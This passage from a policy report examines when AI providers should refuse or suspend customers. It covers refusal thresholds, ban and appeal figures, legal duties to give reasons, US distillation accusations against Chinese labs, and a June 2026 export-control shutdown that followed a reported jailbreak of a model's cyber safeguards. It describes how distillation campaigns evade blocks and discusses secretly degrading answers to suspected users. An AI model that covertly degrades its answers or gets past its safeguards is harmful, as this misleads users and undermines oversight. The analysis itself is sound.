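If a missed case is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal (*W* = 1 and *M* = 9), the threshold is 10%, so a provider with a 19% suspicion should refuse. Refusing has an expected loss of 0.81, and admitting the customer has one of 1.71. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the same provider should admit the customer, because the expected loss from refusing is still 0.81 while the expected loss from admitting is only 0.19. At 19% suspicion, the two options have equal expected losses when a missed case is about 4.3 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

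So the same evidence can justify refusing one customer and admitting another. A request that might help someone engineer a virus probably belongs with the first set of numbers. A small account that might be copying answers about pumps belongs nearer the second, or beyond it, because losing a few thousand answers does a provider very little harm. Criminal courts are at the opposite end from the virus request. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which implies *W* = 10, *M* = 1 and a threshold of about 91%.

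The formula gives an accurate threshold only if the costs entered are accurate, and the obvious mistake is for a provider to count only its own. If the pump laboratory loses a month's work, the provider loses only a subscription fee. A provider that enters 0.1 for *W* when the true figure is 1, and leaves *M* at 9, gets a threshold of 1.1% instead of 10%. The bias is worse in distillation cases, because the provider itself stands to lose and so has a strong reason to set *M* high.

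Very large values of *M* cause a different problem, because they make the threshold too low to apply. If a missed case is 999 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, which is not absurd for a pandemic, the threshold is 0.1%. Nobody can tell a 0.05% suspicion of a stranger from a 0.2% one, so the provider in effect refuses everyone until they prove who they are. Fable 5 treated biology roughly this way at its release. This problem supports verified access programmes more than it supports judging individual customers by suspicion.

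### Asking for documents before refusing

A provider can also choose a measure between admitting a customer and refusing it, such as suspending the account until the holder shows an identity document. An innocent customer then loses ten minutes, or perhaps a day, instead of the account. If that reduces *W* from 1 to 0.1, the threshold for acting falls from 10% to 1.1% when *M* is 9, and from 50% to 9.1% when *M* is 1, so a 19% suspicion exceeds the new threshold in both cases.

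This assumes that the check stops every guilty customer and no innocent ones. In practice, some honest people have no accepted document or won't send a passport to an AI company, and some copiers have good forgeries or pay other people to verify for them. Suppose that 5% of innocent customers fail and permanently lose access. The average harm to an innocent customer is then 0.15, made up of 0.1 for the inconvenience and 0.05 for the lost accounts. The table gives the expected harm of each choice when the provider thinks there is a 19% chance that the customer is guilty, using invented pass rates.

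| Choice | Missed case nine times as bad | Errors equally bad |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | 1.71 | 0.19 |
| Refuse | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Ask for documents; 20% of guilty customers pass | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Ask for documents; 50% of guilty customers pass | 0.98 | 0.22 |

Asking is the best choice in both columns if only a fifth of guilty customers get through, but in neither if half do. The provider would then do better to refuse outright when missed cases are very harmful, and to leave the customer alone when both kinds of error are equally harmful.

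A reversible step is therefore worth taking when it separates guilty customers from innocent ones, and the right step depends on the suspicion. Asking for a passport is a reasonable way to check whether someone is running thousands of fake accounts, but it doesn't show whether the pump laboratory shares staff with the aerospace department. For that, the provider would need a staff list or a letter from the head of the laboratory. The step also has to be reversible in practice, because a hold that nobody reviews for three months harms an innocent customer about as much as a ban.

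### What the ban figures can show

The figures that Anthropic (2026) reports for January to June 2026 can be compared to some extent with those for two earlier periods. The reversal rates below are reversals divided by appeals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
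| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The 2024 row comes from Anthropic (2025). The numbers of appeals and reversals for late 2025 also come from Anthropic. The number of bans for that period is the company's total as cited by No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost their accounts.

The published figures don't show how many of the 11.4 million bans were wrong. If the latest rate, about one in ten, applied to all bans, some 1.2 million would have been wrong. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, the number would be 42,000, or about 0.4% of bans. The true number could also fall outside this range, because Anthropic's reviewers can make mistakes too.

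Users appealed only about 3.5% of account bans. Spammers who don't contest their bans raise the reversal rate relative to the true error rate, and honest users who give up lower it. Some June appeals were probably still pending when the period ended. The provider may also reverse a correct ban to give a user a second chance or to return an account that a thief had misused.

The rise in the share of appeals that succeeded, from 3.3% to 10.6%, matters more than the level. Bans and appeals each grew nearly eightfold, while reversals grew about 25-fold. Anthropic's detectors may have become less accurate as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more generous. Either way, reviewers now reverse enough of the bans they review that appealing is worth an honest user's time.

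The figures are almost useless for assessing judgements about military links, dual use and distillation. Anthropic does not break them down by reason, so they mix copying campaigns with spam and accounts opened from unsupported countries. They also leave out customers Anthropic never admitted, requests it diverted to a weaker model, and cases it missed. A provider could give outsiders a real estimate of its error rate at modest cost by publishing bans, appeals and reversals for each ground, along with the results of a second review of a random sample of unappealed bans.

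### Two disputed suspensions

On a Friday in April 2026, Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts belonging to a company called Belo. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reported that the company received an email that cited a breach of the usage policy, did not identify the rule or the conduct, and linked to a Google form for appeals. Belo's chief executive complained on X, the story spread, and the accounts were working again 15 hours after the shutdown. The only apparent explanation was a false positive, probably from an automated system.

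Fifteen hours is quick, but other users in the same discussion said they had been filling in the form for months without success. Tom's Hardware could not tell whether the publicity had made the difference. If it did, a wrongful refusal does more harm to customers with few followers, such as the pump laboratory. The email also left Belo unable to respond, because it did not name the rule or the kind of activity involved. With those details, an administrator could have checked whether one employee was responsible, and Anthropic could have suspended that person instead of 60.

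Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about what Anthropic's terms forbid. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's API access because OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools in breach of the terms, which forbid building competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rival models is standard in the industry, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety testing. Nobody doubted who the customer was, so better evidence about identity would not have settled the dispute. The break-even formula can't resolve a dispute like this because it only works if everyone agrees on what counts as guilt.

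### Notice, reasons, review and appeal

A provider that refuses a customer access should tell them so and roughly why, have a person review the case, and let the customer respond. These safeguards are usually defended as a matter of fairness, but they also let the provider act on weaker suspicion, because a wrongful refusal does less harm if an appeal restores the customer's access within a day.

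Anthropic offers part of this. Its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* explains that it warns users whose prompts seem to break its policy, that members of a suspended organisation can request a review, and that banned users can export their data, with some restrictions depending on the violation. For API customers, the warnings depend on how much bad behaviour occurs across the whole account. A reseller could therefore receive a warning about one customer's prompts that the pump laboratory would never see.

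American law generally does not require a private company to give reasons for refusing access. Hesai could insist on seeing the Pentagon's unclassified evidence because the Constitution requires due process from the government, but not from private companies such as Anthropic.

The European Union requires more of online intermediaries under its Digital Services Act. These include "hosting services", which store material that users supply. When such a service suspends an account because the user's material was illegal or against its terms, it must give clear and specific reasons, including the facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools and how the user can challenge the decision. Online platforms, which also spread users' material to the public, must normally accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and may not use software alone to decide them.

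Anthropic accepts in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that the Act covers some aspects of Claude.ai, its consumer service, but treats others as outside it. Customers who use the API through a reseller probably don't benefit from this coverage. The Act's duty to give reasons also depends on why the provider acted. If a provider closes an account because a Shenzhen company owns the customer, the duty does not seem to apply, because the reason is unrelated to any material the customer supplied.

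The EU's General Data Protection Regulation can fill some of the gap. It restricts decisions made solely by software that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where a contract makes such a decision permissible, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome. In 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal applied this to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud, and found that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. A freelance programmer who depends on Claude for a living could make a similar argument, while someone who uses a chatbot for recipes would have a much weaker case. Belo could not have used the regulation because it doesn't protect companies.

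### Nationality and citizenship

Treating a customer's passport as evidence of links to a foreign military is legally risky in the United States, although the federal statutes leave gaps. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by national origin in places such as hotels and restaurants, but courts have mostly been reluctant to extend that part of the Act to online services. An older law, known as Section 1981, gives everyone the same right to make contracts that white citizens have. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that it covers ancestry and ethnic characteristics, but not national origin alone. Courts have disagreed about whether it stops private companies from discriminating by citizenship. The federal appeals court for California and its neighbours held in 2024 that it does, in a case about hiring at Meta.

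The law is much clearer in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters. The state's Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids businesses to discriminate against people in the state because of their ancestry, national origin, citizenship, immigration status or primary language. The California Supreme Court applied it to an online payment service in 2019. If the materials scientist from the listed university had moved to a hospital in Sacramento instead of one in Canada, a provider that refused her because she is a Chinese citizen would probably break this law, unless federal law required the refusal.

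Federal law sometimes requires companies to consider a person's nationality. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But the rule does not treat permanent residents as foreign persons, and companies have faced discrimination claims for being stricter than it requires. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export compliance checks had discriminated against non-citizen workers. That case involved employment law, but a provider that demanded a US passport from every customer would be making much the same mistake.

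Anthropic's ownership rule mostly avoids judging people by their language or ancestry because it applies only to companies and organisations. Detectors are a harder case. One that raises a user's suspicion score for writing in Chinese or having a Chinese surname is judging them by language or ancestry, even if no employee intended it. Writing in Chinese is also poor evidence, since the vast majority of people who do so are not copying a model or working for an army.

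### Whether giving reasons teaches evaders

Providers can object that explaining a refusal helps people evade detection. If Anthropic tells a distiller that a shared payment card revealed it, the distiller will use separate cards next time. Evaders do adapt, as the people behind the banned virology platform did. Anthropic allows for this problem in a related setting. In its European terms, it promises to give reasons for removing third-party content unless they would compromise an investigation.

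The objection is strongest against revealing how a provider detected something, and much weaker against revealing what it concluded. If a provider tells a customer "We believe that you are reselling access from an unsupported country", an honest customer can try to disprove it and a dishonest one learns nothing new. Saying only "You have violated our usage policy" protects the detection method no better and gives the honest customer nothing specific to disprove.

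Large-scale evaders can also learn what triggers a ban without being told. Someone running 20,000 accounts can vary the payment cards, timing and network addresses, and see which accounts survive. An honest customer with one account learns nothing from losing it, so honest customers are hurt most when providers withhold reasons. This is a good but incomplete reply to the concern that explanations help evaders, because a plain explanation would still teach them faster than testing, and smaller evaders lack the resources to run such tests.

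How much evidence a provider can show a customer also depends on the type of judgement. A copier that learns its payment pattern was detected can change it in an afternoon. A company told that a listed firm owns 60% of it can sell or hide shares, but that takes longer and leaves records. The judges in the Hesai case were not persuaded that advance notice would lead Hesai to hide its ties. For most refusals over ownership or military contracts, a provider could show the customer nearly all of its evidence, much of which will be public already.

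When the evidence is sensitive, someone other than the customer can examine it. In a 2025 case about automated credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming its explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the material to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A provider could voluntarily do the same with an outside reviewer, or wait to explain the details until it has closed the rest of a network. Either would have helped Belo more than a Google form, without telling a distiller which payment card to change.

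## What government intelligence can add

A provider can question a customer, read its contracts and search company registers, and still not learn what it needs to know, partly because some of the facts are secret. Governments can uncover such facts using methods that companies don't have.

### What each side can see

Providers hold prompts, payment details and network records. These can show which accounts belong together and sometimes who runs them, as when Anthropic matched request metadata to the profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Intelligence agencies may draw on intercepted messages, ownership records, procurement data and human sources, but they don't normally see what people type into Claude or ChatGPT unless the provider gives it to them, voluntarily or under a legal order.

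When checking for military links, a provider is most likely to miss secret contracts and hidden control. The CSET researchers found thousands of Chinese military contract notices, but no classified ones. An intercepted message could show that the Shenzhen company in the ownership example still gave orders to the Singapore holding company after cutting its stake to 49%. Government evidence isn't always secret or strong, though. The Pentagon's public case against DJI relied partly on a news article that any provider could have read.

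When work is dual use, a company doesn't know what somebody will eventually do with it. British and American agencies had suspected for years that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but they learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

A company investigating distillation usually doesn't know whether anyone trained a model on its model's answers, which an informant at the copying company could confirm. Government sources could also reveal the sale of transcripts between two other companies, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls "an elusive vector". AI companies could fill some gaps without government intelligence by comparing records. For example, OpenAI and Google already know whether the accounts copying Claude were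 also copying their models.

### The April 2026 White House memo

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed NSTM-4, a memo on distillation. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memo committed the administration to telling American AI companies about distillation attempts, "including the tactics employed and actors involved". The administration would also help companies coordinate, work with them on best practices and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

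The memo gave providers no names to check, as Defense One (2026) noted. The next day, the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic had publicly accused the same three companies two months earlier.

Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that the memo treats learning from a model's outputs as theft. That is a fair criticism of some of the memo's language, although Kratsios also accepted that legitimate distillation is an essential part of the AI industry.

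### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, and CISA helps defend American networks. The document accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the name Zhipu uses abroad) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

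Five of the six developers on the agencies' list were also among the seven that Anthropic accused in September. The agencies also listed StepFun but not Xiaomi or SenseTime, so a provider that relied on either list alone would miss at least one developer.

The agencies described companies spreading their requests over official APIs, cloud services and unofficial resellers, and sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. SecureWorld reported that StepFun had organised its access around pools of employee accounts. A single provider would struggle to work out this internal organisation from its own logs, so the agencies may have had better sources or combined reports from several providers.

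They also judged that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Under the US intelligence community's standard, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%. If the agencies followed that standard, they left a 20% to 45% chance that the government did not know. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory and read the judgement about awareness as an inference. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* described the practice as tacitly encouraged by Beijing but not directed by it. Tacit encouragement is a stronger claim than awareness, but neither would make a company military-linked.

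The agencies recommended that American AI companies do three things:

- Detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, for example by watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage.
- Subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make them less valuable for training.
- Share intelligence with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, so that they can recognise campaigns spread across several services.

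### Altered answers and innocent users

SecureWorld's examples of the alterations are shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, and a change of style. The provider would not tell the account holder, because a distiller who knew could switch to another route. But the agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators.

Many of the people affected could be innocent. In the earlier example, about four in five flagged accounts were not distilling, but they would still get worse answers. Some of the accounts that were distilling would belong to academics. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that outside researchers commonly distil commercial models, and that people largely accept this as legitimate within limits.

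A banned customer at least knows that something is wrong. If the provider secretly gave the pump laboratory shallower answers, the researchers might miss the flaw they were looking for and report that the controller was safe. They couldn't appeal a decision they didn't know about, so the provider would also be less likely to discover its mistake. Secretly altered answers could fool an honest laboratory for longer than they fool a large distiller such as Alibaba. The agencies report that some large distillers use sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures, and switch routes automatically when a provider tries to block them.

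A provider can reasonably reword its answers to a suspected user on weak evidence if they remain correct and complete, because this does little harm to someone wrongly suspected. It needs much stronger evidence to reduce the depth of the reasoning, and it shouldn't do so secretly where a mistake could injure someone. Giving everyone a summary of the model's reasoning is a fairer defence, because users can see that they are getting a summary.

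### Dates that do not fit

The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before most of the listed models existed.

| Model on the agencies' list | Public release | Out before R1? | Out by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
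| "GPT-4 Mini" (GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini) | July 2024 or April 2025 | Only if GPT-4o mini | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Nano" (probably GPT-4.1 nano) | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Borderline |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | Doubtful |
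| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | Doubtful |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

At least nine of the 12 models came out too late to help train the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions, such as the updated R1 released in May 2025 or V3.2, released in December 2025. If they meant V3.2, DeepSeek could have used all 12 models, but the distillation must have continued well past mid-2025, and the agencies' end date is wrong. Most likely, they merged evidence from different periods under one date range.

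This mistake weakens the agencies' criticism of DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure. They called the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But the figure comes from DeepSeek's report on the original V3, so only data collected before that model's release is relevant, which rules out most of the list. DeepSeek also said in the report that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

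The agencies' account also has smaller problems. It lists Gemini 3 Pro as a source for MiniMax's M2, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro about three weeks after M2 came out. MiniMax could have used it for the M2.1 update of December 2025. The agencies include GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, but OpenAI gives that model away under a licence that does not forbid training on its answers. The dates they give for Alibaba and StepFun fit the models' releases.

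None of this clears DeepSeek, which OpenAI and Anthropic had also accused, but it does mean that a provider shouldn't rely on the advisory to determine when a company distilled a particular model or which of the company's own models benefited. Outsiders can test some of these claims. NSDPI's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, suggested searching a model's writing for linguistic traces of the model it copied.

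The agencies also inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "core" of the companies' strategy. The scale shows that the companies badly wanted the data, but not how much the data improved their models.

### China's response

China rejected the accusations the next day. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, and urged the United States to stop "smearing China", according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). The Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral technique and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

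The ministry also accused the United States of double standards, because American companies distil Chinese models too. This is a good reply to objections to distillation itself, but a weaker one to the agencies, which accepted the technique as legitimate and objected to companies evading access restrictions. American companies have no such restrictions to evade when they distil Chinese models that are published for download.

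Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that the Foreign Ministry did not address any of the allegations against particular companies. Neither ministry mentioned the impossible dates, although pointing them out would have been an easy and effective rebuttal. But a government that does not want to discuss its companies' conduct might stay silent whether or not they were guilty, so its silence is only weak evidence.

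Both governments had diplomatic reasons for their choice of words. Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were expected to discuss AI governance later that month.

### Weighing a warning without seeing its basis

Governments can pass intelligence to a provider in several forms, and the most detailed are usually the hardest to use openly.

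| Form | Who sees it | Use to a provider | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public advisory | Everyone, including evaders | Improving detectors and investigating named companies | Usually omits the underlying evidence |
| List | Everyone | Checking customers' names automatically | Misses unlisted firms, and the reasons may be classified |
| Confidential warning | The company that receives it | Investigating a particular customer | The provider may be unable to explain a refusal |
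| Classified briefing | Staff with security clearance | Understanding and questioning the evidence | Those staff cannot share it with uncleared colleagues or the customer |

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April, would create a public list of companies that carry out these attacks. Just Security argues that the list and regular reports to Congress would reveal part of the government's reasoning, which often stays hidden when officials impose sanctions.

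A provider that receives a confidential warning has to decide how much it adds to the evidence it already has. The answer depends on how much more often the agency warns about guilty customers than about innocent ones:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if guilty ÷ chance of a warning if innocent)

The account with a 19% chance of distilling has odds of 19 to 81. If the agency would warn the provider about 60% of such accounts that are distilling and 3% of those that are not, a warning multiplies the odds by 20, to 380 to 81, and raises the probability to 82%. If the agency were less careful and would warn about 20% of innocent accounts, a warning would only triple the odds and raise the probability to 41%. A 41% probability is enough to refuse a customer when a missed case is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, but not when the two errors are equally bad.

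If the agency is only repeating what the provider told it, which could easily happen with distillation, the probability should stay at 19%. For example, the agencies' advisory described MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours, a detail Anthropic had disclosed in February. If Anthropic treated that as confirmation, it would be counting its own evidence twice.

Secret human sources can also be wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described mobile biological weapons laboratories. German intelligence controlled access to him, so the Americans using his reports could not properly question him. The laboratories did not exist, and he later admitted lying.

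When an agency warns a provider about a customer, the provider can ask, without learning who the source is, how confident the agency is, how old the information is, whether it concerns the customer itself or only a related company, and whether any of it came from AI providers. Agencies can also supply a "tear line", a version of a secret report with the sensitive details removed. If the agency won't answer any of these questions, the provider has reason to investigate, but seldom enough to close the account permanently. Ignoring the warning would also be unwise, because it could count as a red flag under export law. Warnings can also have consequences beyond one customer, and one preceded the June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

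### Limits on sharing

Providers have begun to share information about distillers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. But according to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that providers were sharing little because they were unsure what competition law allowed.

The main American law on this kind of sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from lawsuits when they follow its rules for sharing "cyber threat indicators", such as an attacker's techniques or network addresses, with each other or with the government. It also exempts this sharing from antitrust law. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat.

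The law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, and it has already lapsed several times in two years. A House spending bill introduced on 8 December includes another extension (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Industry groups want the liability protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). He is about to give up the chair, which may make a longer renewal easier.

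Even if Congress renews the law, it may not cover all distillation. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that *solely* breaks a consumer service's terms. The law probably covers the use of stolen API keys, and it may cover large networks of fake accounts. It probably doesn't cover a subscriber who uses their own name and trains a model on the answers when the terms forbid it. Sharing information without the law's protection isn't necessarily illegal, but a provider's lawyers would have to assess each case.

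Just Security recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission clarify how antitrust law applies, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014. The new guidance should distinguish sharing evidence from agreeing on what to do about it. If OpenAI tells Anthropic that a group of accounts is using stolen cards, Anthropic can check its own records and reach its own decision. If the two agree not to serve a particular customer, they risk an unlawful boycott, especially when the customer is a competitor. Separate decisions would also help the pump laboratory, because one company's mistake would be less likely to cut it off from every provider.

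Privacy law imposes different limits. The US Stored Communications Act restricts when companies that carry or store the public's communications may voluntarily disclose them. It is generally stricter about giving customer records to the government than to another company. It allows some disclosures to protect the provider's own property or in emergencies. How far it covers chatbots is unsettled. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as strictly necessary. Companies will usually find it easier to justify sharing a payment card's fingerprint or a suspicious network address than a customer's conversations.

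### What banks' experience suggests

Banks have exchanged information about suspicious customers with the US government for decades. They must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a transaction above a set amount, usually $5,000, involves a crime. The law protects them from liability for reporting and forbids them to tell the customer. Banks may also share suspicions about money laundering and terrorism with each other. The Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, can also send banks names to search for in their records. It treats these names as leads rather than proof.

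FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. A 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, found that 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed some 640,000 of these reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, about 4% of the reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. If that rate held for all the reports, about one alert in 625 led to follow-up.

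The institute wants lighter rules for its members, and its figure leaves out reports that investigators used without contacting the bank. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service have found that the main suspect appears in some kind of bank report in more than four-fifths of the cases they recommend for prosecution. That doesn't show that the report started the case or changed its outcome. But together, the figures suggest that the reports are more useful as an archive to search once investigators have a suspect than as individual warnings.

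A similar duty for AI providers could easily produce more reports than anyone could read. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. If it had to report each ban, it would file about five times as many reports a year as the American financial industry. Banks also file doubtful reports to protect themselves, because regulators punish them for missing a suspicious transaction but rarely for reporting a harmless one.

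Reporting would be more useful if providers reported only coordinated groups of accounts that they had tied to a company or a serious threat, and if the government told them which reports proved right. Banks seldom hear what became of their reports, so they can seldom learn which of their suspicions were wrong. An AI provider without that feedback would have the same problem, and its customers would suffer from its mistakes. The vulnerability clearinghouse Gold Eagle deals with software flaws, not suspicious customers.

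## The June 2026 export control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

From the night of 12 June 2026 until 1 July, no customer could use Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model. The US Commerce Department had forbidden the company to give foreign nationals access without a licence, and Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. The vetted organisations using Claude Mythos 5 also lost access under the same order. The government had never used export control to cut off access to an AI model.

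### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A person close to the company went further, telling Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

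Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the armed forces use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

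Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak (a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards) and told Anthropic. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with White House officials and then with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources said the problem came up on a call about something else, and that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every company's frontier models. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person who said Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials.

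The two sides disagree about how Friday began. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. He argued that the bypass was narrow and that the officials had misunderstood it. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

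Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence, "until further notice", before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had shut down both models for everyone.

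Officials have presented the order as a last resort. One blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the warning (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Amodei had refused to fix the problem. But even by the officials' account, Anthropic had only part of a day to answer. Anthropic also says the government gave it no written evidence.

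### The terms of Fable 5's return

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. That day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. By Tuesday the talks had stalled.

Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June, in a second letter. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The exemption covered more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

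On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) sets out the terms of Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented a customer suing over the order, so its reading is not neutral, but the terms it quotes are clear.

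Anthropic also changed the model's safeguards. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that a new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

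### Two accounts of the evidence

Anthropic maintains that Amazon's report showed nothing unusual. On the night of the shutdown, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic's post of 30 June added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact the first statement did not mention.

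Anthropic tried other models on the same flaws, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all found them. Eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same exploit demonstration. If a Chinese model can find these flaws, withholding Fable 5 does not stop Chinese intelligence from finding them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

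These tests are good evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have unlocked, since a model that finds an easy flaw when its safeguards fail might also find a hard one. Anthropic says the technique reached only low-risk behaviour, which its classifier normally blocks as a precaution. That may be true, but Anthropic had a lot of money at stake.

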